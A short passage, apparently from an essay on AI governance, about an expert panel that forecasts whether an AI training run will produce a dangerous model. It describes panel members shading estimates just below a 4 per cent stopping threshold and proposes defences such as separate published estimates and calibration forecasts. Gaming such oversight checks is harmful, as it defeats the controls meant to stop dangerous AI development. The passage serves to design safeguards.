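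Panel members can cheat too. Those who know that the threshold is 4 per cent and want the run to continue can report 3.9. Collecting each member's estimate separately before they confer, and publishing all of them, makes this harder. Checking the panel's past estimates against outcomes would also help, but it would take many runs. If runs that the panel rated at 1 per cent were really 4 per cent likely to be dangerous, there is a 23 per cent chance that a hundred of them would include two dangerous models or fewer, and the error could go unnoticed. The panel should therefore also forecast things that happen more often, such as how a model will score on its next round of tests.
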